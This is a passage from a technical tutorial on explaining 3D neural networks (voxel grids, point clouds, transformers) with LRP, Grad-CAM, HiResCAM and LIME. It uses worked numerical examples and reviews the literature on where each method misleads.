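| Basic | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Positive-only | about 0.1–0.2 |
| Basic in dense layers, positive-only in convolutions | about 0.8–0.9 |
| The same, with a flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |

The basic rule separated the signs but gave noisy maps. The positive-only rule multiplies relevance only by positive fractions, so every input gets the sign of the explained score. Its maps were smooth, but even frames that counted against the answer had the same sign as the rest. In a gripping network, a flange that lowered a grade and a face that raised it would have the same colour. The combination of rules gave smooth maps that still separated the signs.

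This is why practitioners usually change rules from layer to layer. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues use a special rule at the input, the gamma rule in the convolutions with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01, and the basic rule in the dense layers. "We used LRP" is therefore an incomplete description of a heatmap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, traces many failures to choices that a paper leaves unstated, including modified backward rules.

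### Why a hole receives no relevance

Voxel C has zero relevance under all five rules in the first table because each rule divides relevance according to contributions, and C's contribution is 0 × (−3) = 0. Yet C has the most negative weight of the three voxels, and filling it would reduce the neuron's sum from 3 to 0. On a voxel grid, LRP with these rules can mark the material next to a hole, a slot or the clearance around a flange, but not the empty space itself.

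Mamalakis and colleagues call this "ignorance to zero input" and demonstrate it by subtracting 1 from every pixel, so that the frames became 0 and the background −1, and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. The network's predictions stayed exactly the same, but most of the LRP maps now highlighted only the outlines of the frames and gave the frames themselves no relevance. A new network trained on the shifted images produced very similar maps.

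The same applies to a CAD part, so whether a hole can appear on the map depends on how the engineer coded the voxels. Storing material as 0 and empty space as −1 would let LRP mark holes but not material. The grades would stay the same, provided that any padding the network adds at the edge of the grid is shifted too.

Of the LRP variants that Mamalakis and colleagues tested, only the one with the flat rule kept its map after the shift. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs and ignores their values. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, mention two other rules that can serve at the input. One divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The other is for inputs with known bounds. For voxels between 0 and 1, it gives a filled voxel a share in proportion to its positive weight, and an empty voxel a share in proportion to the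 size of its negative weight. For the same neuron, the shares are:

| Input rule | A (filled) | B (filled) | C (hole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared weights | 1.85 | 0.12 | 1.04 |
| Bounded inputs | 1.71 | 0 | 1.29 |

The bounded rule has the clearest meaning for CAD parts because it marks C on the grounds that material there would have weakened the neuron's response. Binder and colleagues also use it as their input rule. However, it can mark any empty voxel with a negative weight, including those outside the part, not just those in holes. The flat rule gives a coarser picture because every voxel under a filter receives the same share, whether it is in the hole or on the rim.

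### Point clouds and max pooling

In a point network, relevance has to pass back through the max pooling, where the usual rule gives all of a channel's relevance to the point that supplied the maximum. In the earlier example with four points, the score of 2.5 consisted of 2 × 0.9 from point A and 0.7 from point B. A therefore receives 1.8, B receives 0.7, and C and D receive nothing. As with sensitivity analysis, the map of a basic PointNet is blank outside the critical points.

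Binder and colleagues instead divide relevance in proportion to the squared activations at the small pooling windows of an image network. Applied to the whole cloud, this rule would give A 0.87, B 0.55, C 0.13 and D 0.96. D would rank first because it comes second in both channels, although deleting it alone has no effect on the score. D's high value reflects that it could replace A, but the map does not rank the points by how much deleting each one changes the score.

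Below the pooling layer, LRP divides each point's relevance among its three coordinates, and the sum of these three values determines the point's colour. Under the basic rule, this sum is x · ∂f/∂x + y · ∂f/∂y + z · ∂f/∂z, which equals the point's distance from the origin times the rate at which the score changes as the point moves directly away from the origin. With α = 0, the importance formula of Zheng and colleagues has the same form but uses the loss instead of the score. A point near the origin therefore gets little relevance, however much the network depends on it. Moving the origin from the centre of a part to one corner, and correcting the biases to match, would change the relevance map but not the prediction.

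Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran LRP on three data sets of medical volumes and three of point clouds, including ModelNet40. They used the epsilon and gamma rules for convolutional networks, PointNet and DGCNN. LRP tended to concentrate relevance on a very small set of inputs, and the size of this set depended on the rules, which needed tuning for each shape. This makes LRP maps hard to compare across many parts, regardless of how the method ranks in benchmarks.

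### Transformers

Newer 3D networks often use transformers. These represent a shape as a list of vectors called tokens, each describing a region or a group of points. An attention layer computes each new token as a weighted average of the old ones, y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i, and the weights p_ij also depend on the tokens.

This breaks conservation. For a product y = p · x, gradient times input gives p · x to each of the two factors, twice the amount available. Ali and colleagues derive the error for a whole attention layer, where it depends on how the weights vary with the tokens. A second component, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the inputs leaves its output almost unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to nearly zero. The fraction of relevance that survives is

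1 − Var / (ε + Var),

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant in the layer. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% is left.

They remedy this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both layers then become linear, and the basic rule works again. In code, this takes one "detach" command for each. However, the map no longer explains why the network attended to one region and not another, since all relevance flows through the tokens being averaged.

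*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the attention weights in the explanation. It divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product and uses a separate approximation for the softmax that produces the weights. Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than earlier methods in tests on language models and vision transformers. But Nishankar and colleagues found that it retained only 0.29 of the relevance in their image transformers, compared with 0.82 when they held the attention weights constant. On one model, the softmax approximation located the object better even though its conservation error was more than twice as large.

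A reader cannot see such errors in the heatmap. In five image transformers that shrink their token grid in stages, Nishankar and colleagues found that a naive extension of AttnLRP let relevance collapse to zero or grow several-fold, while the heatmaps still highlighted the object. They propose rules for four basic operations (linear maps, products, normalisation and rearrangement) that can be combined to build most attention layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) similarly attaches rules to individual operations in the network's computation graph, so new kinds of layer don't need their own rules.

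*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods also ignore positional encodings, the part of a transformer's input that records where each token belongs. This omission, too, violates conservation. In a 3D transformer that receives coordinates through these encodings, ignoring them would leave out part of the geometry.

Klein and colleagues computed LRP maps for 3D transformers without these newer rules. They used the positive-only rule because the others did not work, and they note that conservation fails. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well current rules would work on 3D shapes.

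Mounmo, Chien and Mitrovic (2026), in *Shape*, trained a transformer with 10.9 million parameters on 61,052 CAD meshes to reconstruct hidden parts of their geometry. Its built-in heatmap colours the regions that the network reconstructs badly, which shows where a part is unusual but not which regions led to a grade. Mounmo and colleagues name LRP as a natural next step and expect existing tools to work without retraining, but they report no LRP maps.

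Applying LRP to the released network involves more than running a library. The network has no trained classification outputs, so someone must first add one or choose another number to explain. LRP would then carry relevance back to a grid of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, but would still have to carry it from there to the surface. Each cell summarises nearby points by their means, standard deviations, minima and maxima, and by an attention layer that normalises its inputs. The minima and maxima can follow the max-pooling rule, but the standard deviations and the normalisation need rules of their own.

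### Do the later layers still matter?

The most serious objection to LRP is Sixt and colleagues' proof that, under the positive-only rule, the map can become almost independent of the network's later layers, which decide between the classes.

Repeated averaging makes the maps for different classes converge. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% across to the other neuron in the layer below. Explaining class 1 starts with relevances (1, 0), and explaining class 2 with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and the two maps look the same. Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% straight down and −50% across, class 1 has (2.5, −1.5) after two layers and class 2 has (−1.5, 2.5). The difference between the classes grows, though noise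 would grow in the same way.

Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix without negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class changes only the scale or sign of the map.

Experiments on image networks showed the same effect. With the positive-only rule, VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on an image containing both animals. Sixt and colleagues also started the backward pass from random relevances. In a network of only six layers, the resulting maps had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction. The maps also converged under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, but not under the basic rule, because it equals gradient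 times input.

Combining the basic rule in the dense layers with alpha-beta in the convolutions helped only partly. In VGG-16, the later layers could then make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker but could not change the details within them. In ResNet-50, a deeper network, the problem remained across the whole image, because its last feature maps measure only 7 × 7 and a few 3 × 3 filters mix them completely. A voxel network may mix its feature maps even faster, because a 3 × 3 × 3 filter covers 42% of a 4 × 4 × 4 map, compared with 18% for a 3 × 3 filter on a 7 × 7 map.

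Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, replied to the related criticism that LRP maps change too little when random numbers replace the weights of the later layers. They gave three reasons to expect limited change. If the early layers ignore a feature, no later layer can make it relevant. Strongly active features are likely to stay influential under random weights. And in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely alter the output. They also blurred the highest-ranked regions and recorded how far the score fell, and several LRP variants did better than plain gradients on this test.

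These arguments weaken the case for ranking methods by randomisation tests, but they don't address the theorem. The cat and spaniel scores come from the same trained network with its weights intact, and a method that produces the same map for both has not explained either score. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input. That would explain how they can expose spurious features and still fail to separate classes.

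This suggests a quick check for the gripping network, comparing the LRP maps for a low-grade output and a high-grade output of the same part. If the two maps are the same apart from scale and sign, they may show which geometry the network responds to, but a designer cannot use them to learn why the part received one grade and not the other.

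## Grad-CAM: which regions activated the filters that favour the class

Sensitivity analysis and LRP carry their results back through every layer to the input. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops at the last convolutional layer and shows where the filters that favour a class responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it for photographs in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Engineers soon applied it to voxel grids of CAD parts. *Learning and Visualizing Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN* (Ghadai, Balu and colleagues, 2017) applies it to drilled holes that are hard to manufacture, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Manufacturing Cost Estimation and Machining Feature Visualization* (Yoo, 2020) applies it to machining costs.

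### From feature maps to a heatmap

On a voxel grid, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run the shape through the network and store the feature maps A_k of the last convolutional layer, one for each filter k.
2. Compute the gradient of the explained score f with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradient over all Z cells of a feature map, which gives one weight per filter: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂A_k(i, j, l).
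4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and set negative sums to zero: M(i, j, l) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j, l) ).
5. Enlarge M to the size of the input grid by interpolation and scale its values to between 0 and 1.

The only difference from the image version is the third index, l. Suppose one filter responds to flat faces and has a weight of 0.5 for the grade "easy to grip", while another responds to flanges and has a weight of −0.2. A cell where their activations are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

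Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its filters respond to object parts, not just edges, and its feature maps still record positions, which the dense layers after it lose. Earlier layers have finer feature maps, but when they applied Grad-CAM to progressively earlier layers of a deep image network, its maps became much worse at separating classes. LayerCAM, a variant listed in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025), uses a different weighting intended for shallower layers.

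Schönhof and colleagues add a sixth step for their CAD parts, multiplying the enlarged map by the voxel grid to confine the colours to the material. Because a filter can respond to a pattern of filled and empty voxels, Grad-CAM can highlight a hole, which the usual LRP rules cannot. The multiplication removes this highlighting, so the step is better omitted when holes or slots are of interest.

### What the ReLU and the scaling hide

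Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative cells in a photograph's map probably belong to other objects, and their maps located objects less well without it. This reason does not apply to a CAD part, which is a single object. If the explained score is a predicted cost, the ReLU keeps the regions that raise it, which a designer needs to see to make the part cheaper, but if the score measures grip quality, the ReLU removes from the map any region that lowers it, such as a flange.

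Selvaraju and colleagues recover the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradient and repeating the calculation. This gives exactly the part of the sum that the ReLU discarded, so a user can instead plot the pre-ReLU sum in two colours.

Scaling every map to the same range hides how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the two animals, although the network now gave both classes almost no probability. They present this as robustness to manipulated images, but it also means that a convincing map for a class is not evidence that the network favours that class. Printing the score and the largest unscaled value beside each map would help readers judge the strength of the evidence.

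### Sixty-four cells for a whole part

*SE3D* (2024), a benchmark of heatmaps for 3D networks, stores single objects in grids with 32 voxels per edge. After three pooling steps, the map has only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, each covering 512 voxels. If a 300 mm part spans the grid, each cell is 75 mm wide. A 20 mm hole, its rim and the flat face around it can all lie in the same cell, and the map then cannot show which of them mattered. The image networks of Selvaraju and colleagues had maps of 14 × 14 cells, more than three times as fine along each edge.

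Interpolation turns the 64 values into smooth colour transitions without adding information. A bright spot in the enlarged map tends to be at the centre of a cell, regardless of the geometry there.

Each cell also depends on more than its own block of voxels. If the network has one 3 × 3 × 3 convolution before each halving and one after the last, a cell in the final layer can depend on a block 38 voxels wide, which is wider than the grid. Heat in one corner of the part can therefore come partly from material elsewhere.

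### The objection to averaging

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to step 3. The same filter response can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. For instance, a flat face near the middle of a part may help a gripper, while one at the far end makes the part tip. Averaging the gradient gives the filter the same weight in both places.

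Take a network with one filter, two cells and the score f = 3 × (cell 1) − 1 × (cell 2):

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM, with weight (3 − 1)/2 = 1 | 2 | 4 |

The score is 2. Grad-CAM gives the most heat to cell 2, which lowered the score by 4. Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

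H(i, j, l) = Σ_k ∂f/∂A_k(i, j, l) · A_k(i, j, l).

This is gradient times input, with the feature maps in place of the input, and it gives the correct contributions of 6 and −4. The formula works in any number of dimensions.

The layers after the last convolution determine how much the choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters. If a single dense layer follows, as in the example, the score is the sum of the HiResCAM values plus the bias. If the network first averages each feature map over all positions and then applies one dense layer, as ResNets do, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map and the two methods give identical maps. With several dense layers, Draelos and Carin can't guarantee that either method shows the regions the network used. The two flat faces that saturate a score can get zero gradient here too, and then both maps are blank.

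A study's published code and formulas should settle which method it used. Schönhof and colleagues give the Grad-CAM formula with averaged gradients, but they describe their 3D implementation as multiplying the gradients by the feature maps and do not mention averaging. Read literally, that description matches HiResCAM.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the objection on a network with a known blind area. They trained an image classifier whose first dense layer had zero weights for the lower 9 of 14 rows of every feature map, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the prediction. The correct class was still among the network's top five for 87.0% of the test images. They then made pictures with two animals of the same species, one of them mostly in the blind area. Grad-CAM's values in the blind area had about 22% of the magnitude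 (the square root of the sum of squares) of the whole map. For HiResCAM, the share was 0%, because cells the network does not use have zero gradient.

HiResCAM's error was the opposite. Its enlarged map was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was unused. The cells just above the blocked rows also depend on pixels below them, which the enlarged map does not show. Coarse cells blur the location of the evidence whichever method is used.

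People may nevertheless prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a network for which HiResCAM is provably exact. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. On chest CT volumes, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would wrongly suspect that the network had learned a shortcut based on regions outside the lungs.

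### Heat on points that cannot change the output

In a PointNet, max pooling passes the gradient of each pooled channel only to the point that supplied the maximum. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all the points and then multiplies the average by every point's activation in that channel.

In the earlier example with four points, the score was twice the maximum of channel 1 plus the maximum of channel 2. Channel 1 has a gradient of 2 at point A and 0 elsewhere, so its weight is 2/4 = 0.5. Channel 2 has a gradient of 1 at point B and 0 elsewhere, so its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. Point D has activations of 0.8 and 0.6, so Grad-CAM gives it 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.55.

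| Point | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Fall in score if deleted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM ranks D first, although deleting D changes nothing, and it also highlights C. HiResCAM highlights only the critical points, and its values add up to the score of 2.5. LRP gives the same values with the usual rule for max pooling.

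However, the Grad-CAM ranking does better when two points are deleted together. Removing its top two, D and A, lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5. Removing HiResCAM's top two, A and B, lowers it only to 2.2, because D replaces A in channel 1 and B in channel 2. Grad-CAM ranks points by how strongly they activate the channels that favour the class, so it also finds substitutes such as D. Leaving out the averaging is better for identifying which points determined this output. The averaged map can be more useful for finding which region of the shape carries the evidence, provided it is not read as a list of the points that produced the score.

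Levi and Gilboa's measure also ranks D first, but Grad-CAM weights the channels for the chosen class, so its maps can differ between classes.

### Getting the values back to the points

In PointNet and DGCNN, every point keeps its own feature vector until the final pooling, so each Grad-CAM value belongs to one input point. PointNet++ instead picks a smaller set of centres and summarises the points around each, so its last feature maps have values only for these centres.

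With an image, enlarging the map solves this problem, because the top-left cell of a feature map corresponds to the top-left of the picture. Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn (2022), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations*, point out that the feature vectors of a point network form an unordered list, which can't be enlarged this way. If the software records where each centre lies, each point can take the value of its nearest centre or a value interpolated from several centres. For example, if a point lies at distance 1 from a centre with value 0.8 and at distance 3 from one with value 0.2, the nearest centre gives it 0.8, while weighting by inverse distance gives 0.65. The first method produces patches with sharp borders and the second produces smooth transitions, but neither adds independent values.

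A value at a centre is also harder to interpret than a value at a PointNet point. *InfoCons* compares the two kinds of network and finds that strong features in PointNet++ do not reliably mark the points that should be critical, because each feature vector mixes a point with its neighbours.

### Accumulated piecewise explanations

Tayyub and colleagues avoid interpolation by explaining the point cloud piece by piece. Their algorithm has an inner loop that covers all the points and an outer loop that refines the result.

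The inner loop works as follows:

1. Classify the cloud and take the score of the target class.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM weights from the last feature maps before the dense layers.
3. Compute the Grad-CAM values, which cover only the points that the network kept as centres.
4. Remove these points from the cloud by moving them to its centre.
5. Return to step 1, so that the network picks other centres, and continue until every point has a value.
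6. Join the partial maps using their raw values, and scale them only afterwards, so that values from different rounds keep their proportions.

A PointNet++ with 128 final centres needs at least eight passes to cover a cloud of 1,024 points. PointNet and DGCNN need only one.

The outer loop then removes the points with the lowest values, runs the inner loop on the rest and repeats this a fixed number of times. Each point's final value is its weighted maximum over all these rounds, with weights that Tayyub and colleagues set by trial. In their example of a table, the first round highlighted one leg, but all four stood out after they removed 75% of the points. The outer loop therefore reveals redundant evidence, just as deleting A reveals the importance of D.

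However, the values on the finished map no longer refer to a single input. The eighth pass, for example, computes values from a cloud in which most of the other points already sit at the centre, and the network's response to such a cloud may have little to do with the original shape. *InfoCons* reports that PointNet classified a cloud with all 1,024 points in one place as a guitar with 99.2% certainty. Taking the maximum, which Tayyub and colleagues call the "most liberal explanation", adds to the ambiguity, because a high value can mean that the point mattered in the complete shape or only after much of the shape had gone.

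### Five point networks and one set of chicken fillets

Pallerla, Bist and colleagues (2026) used Grad-CAM on point clouds in *Smartphone-Enabled Depth-Aware Transillumination Imaging for Detection of Chicken Breast Fillet Myopathies*. They graded 267 fillets for woody breast, a condition that hardens the muscle. An iPhone recorded each fillet as a point cloud and photographed it with light shining through from below. One PointNet used the shape alone, and four networks combined the shape with measurements from the photograph. The researchers computed a map for each of the three grade scores on one test fillet of each grade, which made 45 maps across the five networks.

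| Network | Values per map | Appearance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, shape only | one per point | smooth | 32% |
| PointNet with photograph | one per point | smooth | 76% |
| DGCNN with photograph | one per point | smooth | 80% |
| PointNet++ with photograph | 128 | patchy | 78% |
| Transformer with photograph | 32 | smooth | 75% |

The first maps for PointNet++ and the transformer covered only part of each cloud, so Pallerla and colleagues rebuilt them by assigning every point to its nearest centre. In PointNet++ this takes two steps, first assigning the points to 512 centres and then assigning those centres to 128 others. They attribute the patches in the PointNet++ map to this double grouping, since neighbouring points can end up in groups with very different values. The transformer has even fewer regions, but each is a compact piece of the fillet, and 32 of them are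 enough to show a gradual change from the thick end to the thin end.

How a map looks therefore depends heavily on where the network groups its points, and is a poor guide to the network's quality. Pallerla and colleagues connect the patchy maps of PointNet++ with its unstable accuracy, which varied by 11 percentage points between test sets. On average, though, PointNet++ was more accurate than three of the four networks with smooth maps.

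The PointNet without the photograph is the clearest warning against trusting a map because it looks plausible. Its accuracy of 32% is chance level for three grades of similar size, and its precision of 0.11 and recall of 0.33 are what it would get by giving every fillet the same grade. Its maps still show a smooth, plausible transition from the thick end to the thin end. Activations can vary along a fillet even if the network doesn't use the variation, and scaling stretches small differences over the full range of colours. Averaging also helps make the maps smooth. This network ends in max pooling, so without averaging, only the points that supply a maximum would have any colour.

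Some of the 45 maps were flat, most often those for the fillet's true grade. In these maps the weighted sum was zero or negative at every point, and the ReLU set all negative values to zero. Pallerla and colleagues rightly warn that a flat map does not mean the network had no confidence in that grade. A map of the sum before the ReLU would have shown which regions counted against the grade most and least.

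For the four networks that also used the photograph, the heatmap covers only the part of the calculation that starts from the points, so it cannot show how much of the score came from the photograph. That share may be large, because in the simpler models that Pallerla and colleagues trained on measurements from both the points and the photograph, the most influential measurement was the proportion of the photographed fillet that let almost no light through.

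## LIME: a simple model fitted to the effects of removing pieces

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes pieces of the input in many random combinations, records the score each time and fits a simple model to the results. It needs only the network's outputs, whereas sensitivity analysis, LRP and Grad-CAM need access to its internals. LIME therefore also works on decision trees, or on a network that a supplier offers only as an online service. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mainly for text and photographs.

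### Six steps

1. Cut the shape into d segments.
2. Draw a random list z of d ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a segment and 0 removes it, and build the altered shape. Repeat this many times, often 1,000.
3. Run the network on every altered shape and record the explained score f(z).
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original shape, π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is the kernel width.
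5. Fit a linear surrogate model, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, by choosing the coefficients that minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), summed over the samples.
6. Colour every voxel or point in segment j according to the coefficient w_j.

The term Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of non-zero coefficients, while the standard image software penalises large coefficients.

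The part with two flat faces, whose score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), shows what the regression does. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂:

| Face 1 | Face 2 | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 | 1.25 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.75 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.75 |
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.25 |

LIME gives each face 0.5, whereas sensitivity analysis and LRP left both blank. It finds them because some of its samples lack both faces. But the surrogate is wrong by 0.25 in every row, because the effect of removing one face depends on whether the other is there, and a linear model has no term for this interaction.

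The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.67 here. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can estimate the fit from the samples and show it to the user. Researchers therefore have little excuse for publishing a LIME heatmap without it.

### Where to cut

On a voxel grid, the simplest segments are equal cubes. They need no tuning and are the same for every part, but they ignore the geometry, so one cube can contain half a hole and a piece of flange.

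Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, combine two standard algorithms to divide a point cloud into segments. Farthest-point sampling starts from one point and keeps adding the point farthest from all those chosen so far, which spreads the starting centres evenly over the surface. K-means then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats both steps. The even spread matters because large segments tend to get large coefficients simply for containing more points (Lamarr Institute, *An Explainability Method for Point Clouds*, 2022).

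K-means segments still have no inherent meaning. In *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025) varied the number of clusters on a chair. The top of the chair ranked highest with three clusters, while the front left corner of the seat and the bottom of a leg ranked highest with twelve. The researchers instead trained 16 segmentation networks, one per object category, to find parts such as wings, seats and wheels. These networks were only 65–80% accurate, and each new category needs labelled training data. This may be easier for CAD parts, since the CAD file already separates the part into faces.

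Mulawade and colleagues' method is related to LIME, but it removes one part at a time and records the absolute change in the score, without fitting a surrogate. Like any method that removes parts singly, it can underrate a part when the remaining parts make up for its loss. The wings came out as most important on aeroplanes with two engines, but the fuselage did on those with four, because the engines stayed in place when the wings were removed and still outlined the aeroplane.

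LIME can miss a feature the network relies on if the input is divided into unsuitable segments. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a network known to use a shortcut, recognising some types of scanned document by their printed identification codes. With segments that followed the text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With segments based on brightness and position, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. LIME could miss a registration tab on a CAD part in the same way if the tab's segment also includes the wall behind it.

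Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that for a linear model, a segment's coefficient is the sum of the contributions inside it. If a segment contains a gripping face that contributes +3 and a flange that contributes −3, its coefficient is 0, the same as for a segment that the network ignores. Tan and Kotthaus observed this cancellation on point clouds and recommend using more segments to reduce it.

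But smaller segments dilute large features. Suppose the network detects a face only when all of it is present, and the face is split among p segments. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, with a wide kernel, each segment gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). If the face spans five segments, each gets only 1/16, compared with 1 if it fits in one, so a small feature inside a single segment can easily outrank the face.

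### What "removed" means

On a voxel grid, removing a segment means setting its voxels to 0, but the standard image software replaces a segment with its own average colour by default. In a solid block every voxel is 1, so the average is also 1 and the "removed" block is still there. Its coefficient is then zero however much the network depends on it. Anyone who adapts the software to voxels has to set the replacement value to 0 explicitly.

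Even then, LIME cannot remove a hole, because the voxels inside it are already 0. A segment that contains only empty space therefore always gets a coefficient of zero. To measure a hole's effect, one has to fill it with material. In a point cloud, deleting the points around a hole's rim enlarges the gap in the surface instead of filling it.

There are several ways to remove pieces of a point cloud. Setting coordinates to zero or moving points to the centre keeps the number of points constant but piles them up in one place. Mulawade and colleagues show a chair whose seat and backrest have been removed this way. The pile floats between the legs and may act as a new feature. Tan and Kotthaus instead delete the points, which is possible because a PointNet accepts clouds of any size.

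To remove a piece, Mulawade and colleagues move its points onto a randomly chosen point of the remaining shape. In their example of an aeroplane without wings, none of the network's 16 outputs depended on which point they chose. This must be true for a PointNet, because copies of a point have the same features as the original and so cannot change any maximum. Moving the points is therefore equivalent to deleting them, but it keeps all clouds the same size, which makes them easy to process in batches. In networks that compare neighbouring points, such as DGCNN, the copies can replace real neighbours, so moving points is no longer equivalent to deleting them.

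Whatever the operation, most samples look unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on whole chairs has to score a few disconnected patches of seat and leg, so LIME partly measures how the network responds to such unfamiliar shapes. PointNet tolerates the random loss of half its input points, but LIME removes whole regions. A simple precaution is to look at a few dozen altered shapes together with their scores. If nearly all the scores are close to zero, the regression has little variation to fit, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) links such unbalanced scores to poor explanations.

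Some properties do not correspond to any removable piece of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no set of image patches can explain. A network that grades parts by their overall length would be similar.

### How local the explanation is

The kernel width decides which samples count, and its effect can be large. In the earlier four-point PointNet example, each point can serve as a segment. If one runs all 16 subsets, scores the empty cloud as 0 and applies no penalty, the coefficients are:

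| Point | Very narrow kernel | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 |
| D | 0 | 0.76 |

A very narrow kernel gives the effect of deleting each point alone, so D's coefficient is zero. With equal weights, D ranks first because it replaces A or B in the many samples that lack them. Garreau and Mardaoui proved in general that, with a very wide kernel, a coefficient is the average score of the samples that contain the segment minus the average score of those that don't.

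As with HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, the two columns answer different questions: what one rib does in the finished part, and which regions carry evidence.

Between the extremes of kernel width, even the sign of a coefficient can change. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives an example from tabular data in which the same feature counted for a prediction at one width and against it at another. It recommends wide kernels, partly because all the coefficients vanish at very small widths. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that the coefficients for a linear function are proportional to its gradient, but that poor parameter choices can still make LIME miss important features.

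The effect of a kernel width depends on how distance is measured. Tan and Kotthaus use 0.25, the default in the image software, which measures cosine distance. The weight then depends only on the share of segments removed. It is 0.98 when 10% are missing, 0.50 when half are and 0.02 when 90% are. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses a kernel in which D² is the number of missing segments. With 20 segments and the same width of 0.25, a sample missing half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty term then dominates the regression and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

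The cosine kernel avoids this problem but does little to keep the explanation local. If LIME removes each of 128 segments with probability ½, about 95% of the samples are missing between 53 and 75 segments, and these samples have weights between 0.36 and 0.64. The chance that a sample is missing fewer than 32 segments is below one in a hundred million. The map therefore describes how the network scores shapes with about half of their surface missing.

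GLIME addresses this problem by drawing samples that are close to the original, so they don't need weights. For example, it can remove each segment with a probability of 10%. On photographs, this kind of sampling gave stable explanations after 200–400 samples.

### LIME-3D and its fit

Tan and Kotthaus tested their version, LIME-3D, on a PointNet that classified 89.2% of ModelNet40 correctly. They explained its classifications of 1,000 test shapes, dividing each shape's 1,024 points into 128 segments of about eight points and generating 1,000 altered clouds per shape. The table gives the average fit. The adjusted value corrects for the variation that a model with 128 coefficients can match by chance.

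| Version | Weighted R-squared | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Image LIME applied to points | 0.338 | 0.241 |
| With farthest-point sampling | 0.353 | 0.257 |
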